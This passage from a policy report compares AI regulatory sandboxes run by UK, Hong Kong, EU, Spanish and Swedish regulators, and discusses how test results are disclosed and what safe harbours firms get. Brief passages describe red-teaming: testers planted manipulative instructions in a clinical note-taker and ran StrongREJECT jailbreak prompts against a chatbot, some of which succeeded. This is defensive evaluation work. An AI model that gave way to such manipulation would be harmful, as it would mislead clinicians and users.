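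The MHRA recommended guidance on measuring hallucinations and omissions. It also proposed encouraging the use of retrieval, and advised manufacturers to retest the whole product after any change. Some participants in the workshop on hallucinations wanted to go further and sort uses by risk. They would rule out unsupervised AI wherever a mistake could be severe, and require close supervision for clinical notes and summaries.

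### What the MHRA published and what it left out

The pilot report appeared on 16 October 2025 alongside the MHRA's *AI Airlock simulation workshops* (2025), three reports on hallucinations, explainability and the monitoring of products already in use. None of them is formal guidance. The pilot report covers the methods, numerical results, limitations and gaps for each named product, far more than Singapore's case studies include.

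The report includes some unflattering findings. Philips used a language model to grade summaries of radiology reports, and the model gave higher marks to summaries that contained recommendations, whether or not these were appropriate. The MHRA also criticises the Philips test because, by the MHRA's account, the language model involved had already been trained on the hospital records used. Only the Philips chapter has a disclaimer, which Philips may well have requested. It states that the results imply no deficiency in the product and no extra requirements for the company.

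The MHRA couldn't have published the underlying data because its Airlock team never had access to it. The team also didn't review the companies' technical files, some of which didn't exist yet. It considered this reasonable for an exercise meant to find problems in the rules, but it means that the MHRA's publication of the report doesn't confirm that the figures are correct. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes the tests as only a "snapshot" of the companies' wider validation work.

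The MHRA chose not to record the workshops, so that people would speak freely, and relied on its staff's notes. It counts 40 recommendations from the pilot. The chapter on recommendations has only 12 entries, though several combine more than one proposal.

### The second phase and a note-writing tool

Seven products, out of 51 applications, took part in the second phase. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the agency grouped them around three problems: AI that goes beyond its intended purpose, AI used in laboratory diagnosis, and updates to products already in use. Three of the products were tested, while the other four, including a weight-loss coach and a skin cancer tool, took part only through workshops. The MHRA says that "real-world testing" in the Airlock means using retrospective or synthetic data and is not a clinical investigation. The tests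 therefore can't show how patients fare when doctors act on a product's output.

This time the companies drafted the case studies, as they do in Singapore. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) states that the agency helped shape the hypotheses and advised on methods, while the companies carried out all the tests and analyses. The MHRA wrote the overall report and its 31 recommendations.

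The most informative case is TORTUS, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It is a Class I device, the lowest risk class, so the company declares that it meets the rules and no approved body checks this. Its stated purpose is documentation, but if it adds a statement that nobody made, the note could influence a diagnosis or prescription, which would normally put the software in a higher class. The company calls this "scope drift".

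To measure it, the company built a shadow system that processed the same material in parallel, with the product's safeguards switched on or off, while the doctor's consultation went ahead as usual. The system didn't store the clinical data or show it to staff. Software split each note into pieces and checked them against the transcript and anything the doctor had typed in. A language model then judged whether each unsupported piece could affect a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision. In one of the company's tests on simulated consultations, a note recorded that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos. Nothing in the consultation supported this, and it could have led a doctor to overlook the correct lung disease.

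Without safeguards, 39 per cent of real notes contained at least one such statement, compared with 20 per cent with both safeguards on. Nearly all the improvement came from the Shell, a component that removes or rewrites unsupported text. The other safeguard blocks attempts to manipulate the software. It worked when testers planted manipulative instructions in simulated consultations, but made no significant difference in real ones, where doctors rarely try to manipulate the software. The MHRA concluded that success against artificial attacks is little evidence of how a safeguard will perform in routine use.

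These percentages overstate the danger to patients, because a single doubtful sentence was enough to count a whole note, a language model made the judgement, and the notes were drafts that a clinician still had to review. But a fifth of drafts is a lot to leave to reviewers, and workshop participants raised the risk that reviewers may grow less careful as they come to trust the product.

Members of the MHRA's expert committee pointed out that nobody verifies a Class I device's intended purpose when it enters the market, and TORTUS found no established method for detecting later drift from that purpose. The MHRA proposed requiring manufacturers to keep a product within its intended purpose for as long as it is in use, and said it would consider publishing purpose statements when devices are registered. TORTUS, which had no safe harbour, wrote that drift could take its product into Class IIa,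 the next class up. The MHRA's programme report mentions no change to the product's classification.

### From findings to rules

For several second-phase products, it was unclear when an update would be big enough to need a fresh assessment. Panakeia improved its software for analysing bowel cancer tissue samples without changing its purpose or risk class, and found no clear answer in current guidance. DeepX Health, which makes the skin cancer tool, considered gradually removing the step in which a clinician confirms the AI's output. That would change the risk to patients even if the model stayed the same.

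One solution is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer agrees in advance what updates it will make and what checks they must pass. NHS England drew one up for software that summarises hospital stays. Under that plan, an update cannot go ahead if it fails checks on measures such as hallucinations or completeness.

A draft of the Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 would put such plans into law. The draft came out while the MHRA was still reporting on the Airlock's second phase, so it is hard to establish the Airlock's influence on it. The provisions would apply only to products that an approved body oversees, which excludes Class I devices such as TORTUS.

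The pilot's findings also went to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA launched in September 2025 to advise it on new rules. Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated the second phase, found strong support for the Airlock, but participants most consistently asked for clearer guidance based on its findings.

The health department has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock*, the agency announced the phase's launch on 6 October 2026 and is taking applications. This phase focuses on overseeing devices throughout their working lives. Academics and others with possible solutions can now apply, as well as manufacturers. A separate Airlock for AI in mental health opened on 23 November.

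### Eleven products and a helpful regulator

Eleven products have completed the Airlock, and only seven of them were tested. That may be enough to find gaps. One note-writing tool can show that nobody checks a Class I device's stated purpose, and testing 50 more would add little evidence. But 11 products are too few to show how common a fault is across the market, particularly when the MHRA picks companies that are ready to cooperate.

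Because the MHRA takes part in the Airlock, its staff hear about failures directly. They can compare what several companies found and publish it without waiting for each company to volunteer its results, and they have the power to change guidance. Yet they also spend months helping companies whose products they regulate. Financial supervisors with test schemes face the same tension. The University of Nottingham's evaluation of the pilot found that companies gained publicity and legitimacy from taking part, and it identified the balance between independence and constructive guidance as key to a sandbox. The MHRA has its own interest in reporting success, since one of the pilot's four objectives was to secure funding for later years. In the second phase, NHS England had a product in the programme and was represented on the governance board.

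The published reports don't suggest that the MHRA has been lenient with any company, and they include unflattering results. The scheme's main weakness is in verifying companies' tests. The agency recommended encouraging retrieval after a test that AutoMedica designed with its help and ran itself, on data the Airlock team hadn't seen. An outside laboratory could rerun a sample of each company's tests, which would cost far less than repeating them all.

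Companies can also use the regulator's name to lend their products credibility. TORTUS's *MHRA AI Airlock Phase 2 Report*, for example, is a web page that promotes the Shell to customers, although the MHRA did not run the tests or certify the product.

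## Financial regulators' test schemes in Hong Kong and the UK

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) both run AI test schemes for firms that they also supervise. A bank that finds a fault during the tests discusses it with an organisation that can later investigate and fine the bank. The regulator learns about faults early, but the bank has a reason to withhold some of them.

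### Hong Kong's sandbox for banks

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) supervises Hong Kong's banks and is the territory's de facto central bank. It runs its generative AI sandbox with Cyberport, a technology hub with its own AI supercomputing centre. Cyberport provides computing power and technical help, while the HKMA gives banks supervisory feedback. Singapore's sandbox does not provide computing power.

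Because the banks share Cyberport's machines, the HKMA considers whether an applicant will use them fairly. The other selection factors, according to the HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), are how innovative and complex the proposal is and how much the rest of the industry could gain from it. The first cohort ran from early 2025 to 31 October that year, with 10 banks, four technology partners and 15 use cases chosen from more than 40 submissions. Some banks worked on credit checks or customer chatbots, and others tried to detect fraud and deepfake videos.

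The second cohort is about twice as large as the first. The HKMA (2025) selected 27 use cases, involving 20 banks and 14 technology partners, from more than 60 proposals. The HKMA (2025) introduced workshops to help banks prepare, where they could meet technology providers and turn a problem, such as deepfake scams, into something they could test. One theme is using AI to control the risks of other AI.

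It is unclear what a bank has to report, because the HKMA's final report sets out no minimum list of results that banks must hand over. When it announced the first cohort, the HKMA promised guidance in an "interactive and iterative manner" throughout the trials and said it would share best practices with the industry, according to the text reproduced by Caproasia. Banks evidently still gave the HKMA detailed information, since the final report includes individual banks' prompts, model settings and some scores.

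### What the Hong Kong banks tried

The HKMA published the report on the day the first cohort ended. It told every institution it authorises about the report in a circular, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025). At the closing symposium, the HKMA (2025) unveiled a pilot chatbot that answers questions about the sandbox's lessons. The report lists the participants in an appendix but refers to them in the text as "Bank A" or "a participating bank".

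Hallucination gets the most attention. One bank changed the settings that control how a model picks its next word. A low "temperature" makes the model favour the most likely word, and the bank suggested values of 0.1 to 0.3 for answering customers' questions about products. Other banks instructed their models to use only the documents supplied, to quote the sentences that supported an answer, or to give no answer unless confidence was high. Combining such instructions worked best, but the banks didn't consider instructions alone enough for high-stakes uses.

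The HKMA describes these mitigations as "verified", but its report gives no hallucination rate before or after any of them. The rates matter because some of the fixes have obvious limits. For example, a lower temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but they can still be wrong.

Another bank found that fine-tuning itself caused errors. The errors came from the names of the bank's products and services, perhaps because they didn't read like ordinary language. The bank replaced the names with placeholders and filled in the real ones from a database afterwards. This is a useful warning for any bank that plans to train a model on its own documents, though there is no figure for how often the errors occurred.

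To test its chatbot for bias, a bank wrote pairs of questions that differed in only one detail, such as the customer's age or gender. It masked that detail in the chatbot's answers and then compared their wording, meaning and tone. The bank assessed more than 500 results, but the HKMA doesn't report what it found. The HKMA says the bank planned to reduce bias by instructing the chatbot to be neutral and adding a filter that rewrites customers' questions before they reach the model.

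The report gives a poor example of such a filter. It changes a question about "an elderly retiree" into one about a person with "a low-risk tolerance and fixed income". The change is supposed to stop the model making assumptions about age, but it introduces the assumption that elderly retirees avoid risk and live on fixed incomes. Many retired people are comfortable with investment risk. A bank that copied the example could treat its older customers alike, and testing the chatbot with and without the filter might have revealed this.

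The clearest measured effect comes from a bank that used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model to draft suspicious transaction reports, which banks file when they suspect money laundering. The bank scored the drafts with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a text overlaps with one written by a person, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores stayed below 0.02 when the bank only improved its prompts, and rose above 0.86 after it fine-tuned the model on 1,000 sample narratives.

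The HKMA calls this excellent performance. The scores show that the model learned to write like the bank's experts, but a draft that named the wrong account holder would lose very little on either measure. Scores that high are also unusual for free text. The reports may be formulaic, or the test examples may have closely resembled the training examples. The HKMA doesn't say how many reports were in the test, so it is hard to tell.

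The HKMA's report gives figures more often for good results than for bad ones. Banks reported spending 30 to 80 per cent less time on suspicious transaction reports and case narratives. The time needed to process one kind of memo fell from a day to five minutes, and users rated 86 per cent of outputs favourably. The report doesn't explain how the banks measured these results. It also gives a remedy for most of the failures it describes. The HKMA may have wanted a practical guide and left out unsolved problems, or banks may have mentioned mainly the problems they had already solved.

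### Testing on real customers in the UK

The FCA's AI Live Testing takes firms at a later stage than the Hong Kong scheme. Most of the Hong Kong trials took place in a controlled environment, although one bank asked volunteer customers to try its AI-generated market videos before launch. In the UK scheme, firms put their AI systems on the market and monitor what happens to real customers. Firms that still need computing power and artificial data can apply to a separate FCA scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox, which is closer to Hong Kong's.

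The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, from January 2026, sets the entry conditions. The AI must matter to financial services, so a tool for marketing or human resources may not qualify. The firm needs a working prototype that it plans to deploy within a few months. It must already have done some testing, identified the risks specific to its system and worked out how to measure them once customers use it. If the activity requires FCA authorisation, the firm should normally have it already. The firm must be willing to "work openly and collaboratively" with the FCA and with Advai, a London company that provides technical support.

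Officials and Advai first discuss the system with the firm, including what could go wrong and which rules apply. They then assess whether the firm's planned tests, safeguards and monitoring deal with those risks. The firm runs the live test itself, and the parties evaluate the findings together. The FCA may ask for the monitoring data.

The FCA's original plan, *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025), gives the example of a lender that uses AI to decide who gets credit. The lender and the FCA might track approval rates and interest rates across demographic groups and regions. To limit the damage from a mistake, the lender could cap the number of loans during the test, have staff review decisions, and agree in advance when to switch the model off.

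The FCA chose seven firms for the first cohort and later announced eight for the second (FCA, 2026). PYMNTS's *UK Regulator FCA Launches Supervised AI Trials for Banks* lists the first cohort's uses of AI.

| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows, UBS |
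| Uses include | Debt resolution, financial advice, customer service, complaints, guidance on spending and saving | Investment support, credit score insights, payments by AI agents, detection of money laundering, identity checks |

The FCA described the second group as "eight new firms", but Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, was in both groups. The two groups therefore include 14 different firms. The second announcement lists the firms separately from the uses, so a Barclays customer can't tell from it which AI system Barclays is testing.

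Participants get advice on testing and on the rules. The FCA may also give a firm individual guidance on how a requirement applies to it, or waive or modify the requirement. It doesn't audit or certify the system. It can end a firm's participation at any time, and its terms contain no relief from enforcement. A waiver changes only what a firm has to do from then on, so it wouldn't help a firm that discovers halfway through the test that it has been breaking a rule.

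In the 2025 proposal, the FCA said it could use these tools to provide "regulatory comfort". The 2026 terms list the same tools but use the phrase "regulatory steers and support", which sounds less like a promise.

### An evaluation postponed to 2027

In April 2025 the FCA planned to publish interim findings from AI Live Testing where appropriate, followed by an evaluation in spring 2026. By January 2026 it had moved the evaluation to the end of that year, saying that live testing can take months. When it announced the second cohort, it moved the date again, to the first quarter of 2027. It had therefore published no evaluation by early December 2026.

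The FCA has published more general lessons in *AI in financial services* (2026), which came out on 19 October. It gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from AI Live Testing, the Supercharged Sandbox, and the FCA's supervisory work and other contacts with industry. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that firms had struggled to see how existing rules applied to AI and that a parliamentary committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. The guidance concentrates on how firms treat customers, who is accountable for AI within a firm, and how to keep services running when something fails. In November the FCA (2026) added an online platform with real examples of AI use in finance.

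### Lessons without names

The HKMA pooled the banks' lessons, so other banks can learn, for example, that product names confuse a fine-tuned model without knowing which bank found this out. A bank may also share its prompts and failed attempts more readily if customers and journalists can't connect them to it. But there were only ten banks, so competitors could probably guess some of the identities, and the anonymity offers no protection from the HKMA.

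Readers can't follow one product from risk to test to fix. When the HKMA writes that "several banks" used a technique, readers can't tell whether three did or eight, or whether the bank with a good result is the one that reported a problem elsewhere. Other researchers can't ask the bank for details. Customers are in the same position as those of Singapore's unnamed retailer.

The FCA has named its participants and promised an evaluation, but the measures it proposed in 2025 mostly concern the scheme itself: how many firms applied and tested successfully, what kinds of model they used and for what, the potential effect on markets, and evidence of good outcomes. The FCA could report all of these without disclosing how any firm's system performed or what went wrong. The scheme's terms commit the FCA to "seek appropriate approvals" before it shares confidential information externally, but don't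 specify whose approval it needs or what happens if a firm refuses.

The evaluation may therefore be another pooled report with a list of names attached. The UK's medicines regulator has shown that more detail is possible by publishing error rates for named products. The FCA also has a stake in the outcome, because the evaluation will help determine whether AI Live Testing becomes permanent.

The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 consultation responses from firms and other organisations. Most respondents wanted the FCA to promote shared learning, and respondents repeatedly asked it to publish success stories and anonymised case studies. One said that firms find examples from their peers more convincing than theoretical advice.

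Some respondents made a better suggestion, that the FCA publish anonymised performance ranges for similar uses of AI. A bank could then see whether its complaints chatbot made more mistakes than others, and no firm would have to publish a bad score under its own name. This would require enough firms with similar products and an agreed way to count mistakes. With 14 firms and a wide mix of uses, the FCA probably doesn't have enough similar products yet. The HKMA might have had enough chatbots to publish such ranges for hallucinations.

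### Reporting a failure to one's own supervisor

If a bank's AI complaints assistant had been rejecting valid complaints from customers who write poor English, other banks would benefit from hearing about it. But the failure might also breach the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, so the bank would be giving the FCA evidence against itself by reporting it.

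Authorised firms have a general duty to tell the FCA about anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know, so a bank couldn't lawfully hide a serious failure by staying out of the scheme. It has more freedom over whether to report smaller matters, such as a doubtful test result or a fault that staff caught before it affected anyone. These are often the most useful to other firms and the easiest to leave out of a meeting with officials.

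The problem is probably milder in Hong Kong, where a failure in a controlled trial usually harms no customer. Even so, the HKMA's report contains no safe harbour. The HKMA offers banks a "risk-controlled environment" and supervisory feedback, and it does not attribute findings to named banks.

The FCA's assurances are mostly about secrecy. It treats what firms share as confidential, and Advai's staff have signed confidentiality agreements. These measures may reassure a firm that worries about competitors, but they don't restrict what the FCA's supervisors can do with the information. In its 2025 proposal, the FCA expected firms to act in good faith and share all necessary information, but promised nothing about enforcement in return. EU law, by comparison, gives relief from fines to some sandbox participants who act in good faith. In a blog post inviting applications for the second cohort,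 the FCA said that what firms share about their difficulties with the rules gives it "material intelligence", including on key risks.

Respondents to the consultation wanted firms' dealings with AI Live Testing kept separate from supervision. A small number of firms asked for a safe harbour, so that those that shared their findings, including failures, would receive "proportionate regulatory comfort".

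A few respondents also raised the rules under which the FCA can penalise senior managers personally if they fail to take "reasonable steps" to prevent a breach. It isn't clear what counts as reasonable for AI, and respondents said that managers might hold back for fear of the personal consequences. A safe harbour might therefore achieve little if it covered the firm but not the manager who had to approve the disclosure.

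The small number of requests for a safe harbour may understate firms' interest in one. The FCA asked what was stopping firms from deploying AI, whether its proposal would help, and whether respondents had any other comments, but it didn't ask about enforcement. Only 15 of the 67 responses came from firms it regulates, which have the most to lose.

The FCA replied that it would consider the suggestions. Its January 2026 terms include neither a safe harbour nor separation from supervision. The October guidance combined lessons from the tests and from supervisory work. That month, Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported lawyers' warnings that the FCA was preparing supervisory and enforcement action over AI failings it had detected at more than 200 firms. Latham & Watkins also expected closer scrutiny.

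Only 14 firms have taken part in AI Live Testing, so nearly all of those failings must have come to light in other ways. Nothing the FCA has published suggests it has punished a participant for something disclosed during a test, and doing so would be unwise while it still needs volunteers. Firms also have reason to be candid, since a supervisor is likely to be harsher about a fault it discovers later. But news of a coming crackdown will probably make compliance officers more careful about what they disclose in meetings.

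An intermediary could make it easier for firms to be candid. Confidential reporting schemes in aviation work in a similar way, letting pilots report mistakes to someone other than the regulator that can punish them. Advai has the technical knowledge for this role, but it is not independent because it works for the FCA. Its staff use FCA laptops and email addresses, and the FCA passes it everything that firms provide.

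The FCA could instead promise not to fine a firm or its managers over a fault that the firm reported promptly during a test, as long as the firm had not been reckless and compensated any customers who lost money. The FCA would give up a few possible fines, but it would be more likely to hear about faults while they affected only a small group of customers.

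## The European Union's regulatory sandboxes and model reports

Under the European Union's AI Act, authorities may not fine a company for breaking the Act if it tests an AI system in a regulatory sandbox, keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Some British firms asked the FCA for this protection and didn't get it. A company in an EU sandbox can also block publication of the final report on its test. Under the same law, developers of the most capable AI models report to the European Commission's AI Office on the risks they found and what they did about them.

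The AI Act dates from 2024. Its strictest rules are for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. Before a company sells one, it must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. The company can sometimes do this itself, but otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU rules.

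In July 2026 the EU changed many of the AI Act's details and deadlines. The amendments took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the whole Act will be in effect in 2028.

### A later deadline and a possible EU-level sandbox

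Each member state must have at least one AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original Act required. A state can run one jointly with others or join an existing sandbox that gives it equivalent coverage. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the amendments as a whole partly to delays in preparing technical standards for high-risk systems and in setting up the national bodies that would apply the Act.

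The amendments also allow, but don't require, the AI Office to open its own sandbox. It would serve AI systems that the Office supervises directly, mainly those built on a general-purpose model by the company or corporate group that developed the model, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Smaller companies would get priority.

The Commission has to set common rules on practical matters such as who may join and how a company leaves. It drafted these rules for consultation in 2025, and *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) still cites that draft as the current version.

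### From the sandbox plan to the annual report

Articles 57 and 58 set out the process. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows how they now read. For example, a company that has built a tool to rank job applicants, but doesn't know whether the tool treats older people fairly, can apply to the national authority, which must answer within three months. Small companies pay nothing, though they may be charged for exceptional costs.

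The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. It covers a limited period before the product goes on sale and must include suitable safeguards. If the company wants to try the tool on real applicants, the plan must also set out how it will do so.

During the test, the authority explains what the law requires and helps the company identify risks, especially to health, safety and fundamental rights, and check whether its mitigations work. The data protection authority also takes part because the tool processes personal data. If the tool marks down older applicants, the company must address the problem adequately. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can suspend the test or end the company's participation, and it must inform the AI Office.

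Article 57 doesn't specify who chooses the tests. In the sandbox projects that Buscemi and colleagues have in mind, a technical tester selects them in consultation with the company, and the authority can require a minimum set. They acknowledge a conflict of interest, because a company could make its product look good by leaving out the test it expects to fail. Their software therefore records which tests the participants selected, so the authority can check what is missing.

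The process produces four main documents:

| Document | Contents | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox plan | What the company will develop or test, and with what safeguards | The company and the authority |
| Written proof | The activities that the company successfully carried out | The company, on request, and anyone it chooses to show |
| Exit report | Activities, results and lessons | The company and the authority; others only on certain conditions |
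| Annual report | Progress, incidents, best practices and lessons from the whole sandbox | The AI Office and the member states' AI Board; the public gets the report or an abstract |

The annual report is the only one of the four that the public is certain to see in some form. The first annual report is due a year after a sandbox opens, so a country that just meets the 2027 deadline need not report until August 2028. The report must cover incidents and lessons, but the law doesn't require it to name companies or give their test results. An authority could comply with a pooled account like the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's, which described what its banks had learned.

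Buscemi and colleagues read Article 58 as requiring the AI Office to collect aggregated findings from sandboxes, which would require results in a comparable format. But the provision they cite only requires sandboxes to help develop tools for testing and benchmarking. Comparable results would be very useful, but Articles 57 and 58 don't oblige the authorities to produce them.

### Who may read an exit report

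The national authority writes the exit report and gives it to the company. The Commission and the AI Board may read it only if the company agrees, and they must then respect the Act's confidentiality rules. The report can be published only if the company and the authority both explicitly agree, and Article 57 doesn't require either to give a reason for refusing. Published reports go on an EU website for sandboxes.

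A company with a good report will want to show it to the notified bodies that assess its product and the market surveillance authorities that police products on sale, because they must take it "positively into account" and use it to speed up their work to a reasonable extent. A company with a bad report doesn't have to show it to them. But the authority that ran the sandbox will still know what happened, and it may also enforce the Act. Spain has given both jobs to one agency, AESIA.

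Article 57 gives no access to an employer considering the recruitment tool, or to the applicants it ranks. If an authority suspends a test because nobody could make the system safe enough, it must tell the AI Office, even if the company objects. But if the company found and fixed a fault, the Commission needs the company's permission to read how. Other companies would probably learn more from the fix than from the suspension.

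The annual report could fill part of this gap, since an authority can describe a fault and its fix without naming the company. But in a small country with few participants, competitors may guess which company it was, as they probably could with Hong Kong's ten banks.

### What Article 78 keeps confidential

Article 78 applies to the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and everyone else involved in applying the Act, a group that probably includes outside testers. They must protect intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. The article also protects inspections and investigations, court and administrative proceedings, national security and classified information.

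Officials may ask only for data that they strictly need to assess a system's risk or use their legal powers. They must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. These rules give companies a stronger assurance than a promise of discretion, because they limit how much data the authority holds. Deletion also means that an authority may no longer have the data when a researcher wants to reanalyse an old test.

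Despite the confidentiality rules, authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings, and criminal law can require people to hand over evidence. Article 78 also preserves the exceptions in EU trade secrets law, which cover journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing. The Commission and member states can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a suitable confidentiality agreement.

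It is less clear whether a bad test result counts as confidential business information. A company could argue that publishing its recruitment tool's error rate would help competitors and put off customers. An authority could reply that nobody can learn how the tool works from its error rate. The article allows both views, but the question is less urgent because the rule on exit reports gives the company a veto anyway.

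Like the FCA's promise of confidentiality, Article 78 doesn't stop an authority from acting on what it learns.

### What good faith protects against

Article 57 protects a company in a sandbox from fines if it keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection can extend to other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for that law actively helped supervise the system and gave guidance on how to comply.

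| Possible consequence | Does good faith protect the company? |
|---|---|
| Fine under the AI Act | Yes, if it also keeps to the plan and terms |
| Fine under another law | Yes, if the authority for that law helped supervise and gave guidance |
| Order to suspend the test | No |
| Damages claim by an injured third party | No |

Suppose the recruitment company tries its tool on real applicants, and the tool wrongly rejects a qualified woman of 58. The authorities can't fine the company if it did everything they had agreed. But the woman can still sue if national or EU law gives her a claim, and their approval of the plan doesn't transfer the company's liability to the state. An exit report describing the fault might help her case, which is one reason a company might refuse to publish it.

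Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, adds that an authority could still declare that a participant had broken the law, even if it couldn't impose a fine. Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, suggests requiring participants to have insurance against third-party claims. This seems sensible because injured people would be more likely to receive compensation, and a start-up could take part without risking bankruptcy over one bad test.

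The wording on fines leaves some doubt about who qualifies. The sentence on liability covers "providers and prospective providers", meaning companies that already sell an AI system and those that plan to, but the sentence on fines mentions only prospective providers. A company bringing an existing product into a sandbox would be wise to ask about this first.

The good-faith condition is also about following guidance. Unlike a safe harbour for disclosure, it doesn't expressly reward a company for voluntarily reporting a fault that officials would otherwise have missed. It doesn't offer lasting immunity either, so a company that later sells the tool with the same fault will probably be held responsible like any other company.

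### Does a sandbox suspend any rules?

Early financial sandboxes sometimes relaxed rules for participants, and writers disagree about whether the EU's AI sandboxes can do the same. In their earlier overview, Buscemi and colleagues write that authorities may grant temporary exemptions from duties such as documentation and logging. Ahern thinks the Act's relevant rules still apply, because otherwise there would be no need to promise companies that they won't be fined.

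Ahern's reading fits the text better. Articles 57 to 59 require authorities to use their existing discretion in a way that supports innovation, but give them no general power to waive a company's duties.

The rules make a narrow exception for tests in real-world conditions. Outside a sandbox, such a test may last up to six months, can be extended once for another six, and must appropriately protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Article 76 lets authorities drop both the time limit and this protection for tests inside a sandbox. A longer test makes sense when officials are supervising it, but it is hard to see why supervision should remove the condition on vulnerable people. Article 58 still requires the authority to agree safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights.

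Article 59 also lets some participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest in an area such as health, the environment, energy, transport or public services, and anonymous or synthetic data must be inadequate for the task. The company must keep the data in a separate, protected environment, not use it for decisions about the people concerned, and delete it afterwards. A hospital software company might qualify, but the recruitment tool almost certainly wouldn't.

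When a project uses Article 59, the authority must publish a short summary of the project's aims and "expected results", which it could write before any testing. The test results go into the company's technical documentation, which the public doesn't see.

### Spain's twelve projects

Spain opened a pilot sandbox for high-risk systems well before the deadline. According to Ahern, the organisers received 44 applications between late December 2024 and the end of January 2025, and chose 12. Testing began on 3 April 2025. Innovation or technical complexity counted for 20 per cent of an applicant's score. The organisers also wanted a varied group so they could learn about several industries at once.

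The systems in Spain's sandbox included a credit-scoring tool, a facial recognition system and software that compares job applications with a job's requirements. Others transcribed emergency calls, warned early of incidents in crowds and monitored patients by telephone. Spain's data protection agency and medicines regulator were involved, so a company could hear from several authorities in one place.

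The pilot's rules put participants' business plans, intellectual property and trade secrets under a "strict regime of permanent confidentiality". The same regime covers the data and information that companies supply, a much broader category. Trade secrets usually lose their value with time, and a fault in a 2025 credit-scoring model is unlikely to embarrass anyone in 2040. A rule that expired after some years would have protected the companies nearly as well and let researchers study the cases later.

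Spain planned from the start to make the sandbox's technical guides available to everyone, along with a report on good practice. In December 2025 AESIA published 16 guides based on the pilot. They cover subjects such as risk management, human oversight, data quality, cybersecurity and incident reporting, and include checklists. Companies that never applied to the sandbox can use them to prepare for the Act.

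Spain's approach resembles what Singapore did with its testing pilot, except that Spain's guidance explains legal duties. The guidance is probably the most useful thing an EU sandbox has produced so far. However, it doesn't describe what happened in the 12 projects, so a bank can read how to manage risk in a credit-scoring system without learning what went wrong with the one in the sandbox.

### A chatbot that failed its first test

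A smaller pilot shows what an exit report might contain. EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that prepares countries for running sandboxes, worked with an Italian start-up whose chatbot helps organisations write data protection impact assessments. In these documents, an organisation works out how its use of personal data might harm people. The chatbot asks questions in English, French or Italian and drafts the assessment from the answers.

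As outside testers, Buscemi and colleagues ran StrongREJECT, a public set of prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. A "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks succeeded. The start-up added safeguards, and the chatbot resisted better when the testers tried again. Legal experts then assessed the remaining risk. The testers' report became an appendix to the official exit report.

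A sandbox should encourage this sequence, in which someone finds a weakness before release, the company fixes it and the testers check the fix. But the published account doesn't describe the safeguards or give success rates for the attacks, so "non-trivial" could mean 5 per cent or 50. Another company would learn that it should run this kind of test, but not which defence to buy or build.

The testers also checked how well the chatbot completed assessments with different models and in different languages. They don't report the results, even though a faulty assessment is the failure most likely to affect the chatbot's users.

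The pilot was only a partial trial of the EU system. The EUSAIR consortium stood in for the national authority, so the start-up wasn't exposing its faults to an organisation that could later punish it. Buscemi and colleagues were also testing their own reporting software, and they present the pilot as evidence that parts of it are feasible.

### Sweden's published case

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, has published its reasoning about a named project. The case predates the AI Act and comes from a separate sandbox for data protection questions. Two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, worked with the research centre AI Sweden to predict which heart failure patients would soon return to hospital. They wanted to learn from both providers' patients without combining the records.

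Their solution was federated learning. Each provider trains a model on its own patients' records and shares the model's parameters, the numbers it has learned, while the records stay where they are. But the parameters may still reveal something about individual patients, in which case sharing them could amount to sharing personal data.

IMY's report of March 2023 covers the legal questions and names the participants. Other hospitals could follow its reasoning and compare their own plans with it. Publication was easier than it would be for a commercial product that had failed a safety test, because the participants were mostly public bodies and IMY gave legal guidance without testing the model.

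A technical test would have raised its own problems. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If a test finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the test may be too weak. If a test wrongly picks out one record in a thousand, one false alarm among 1,000 patients is normal, so a few real leaks could pass unnoticed.

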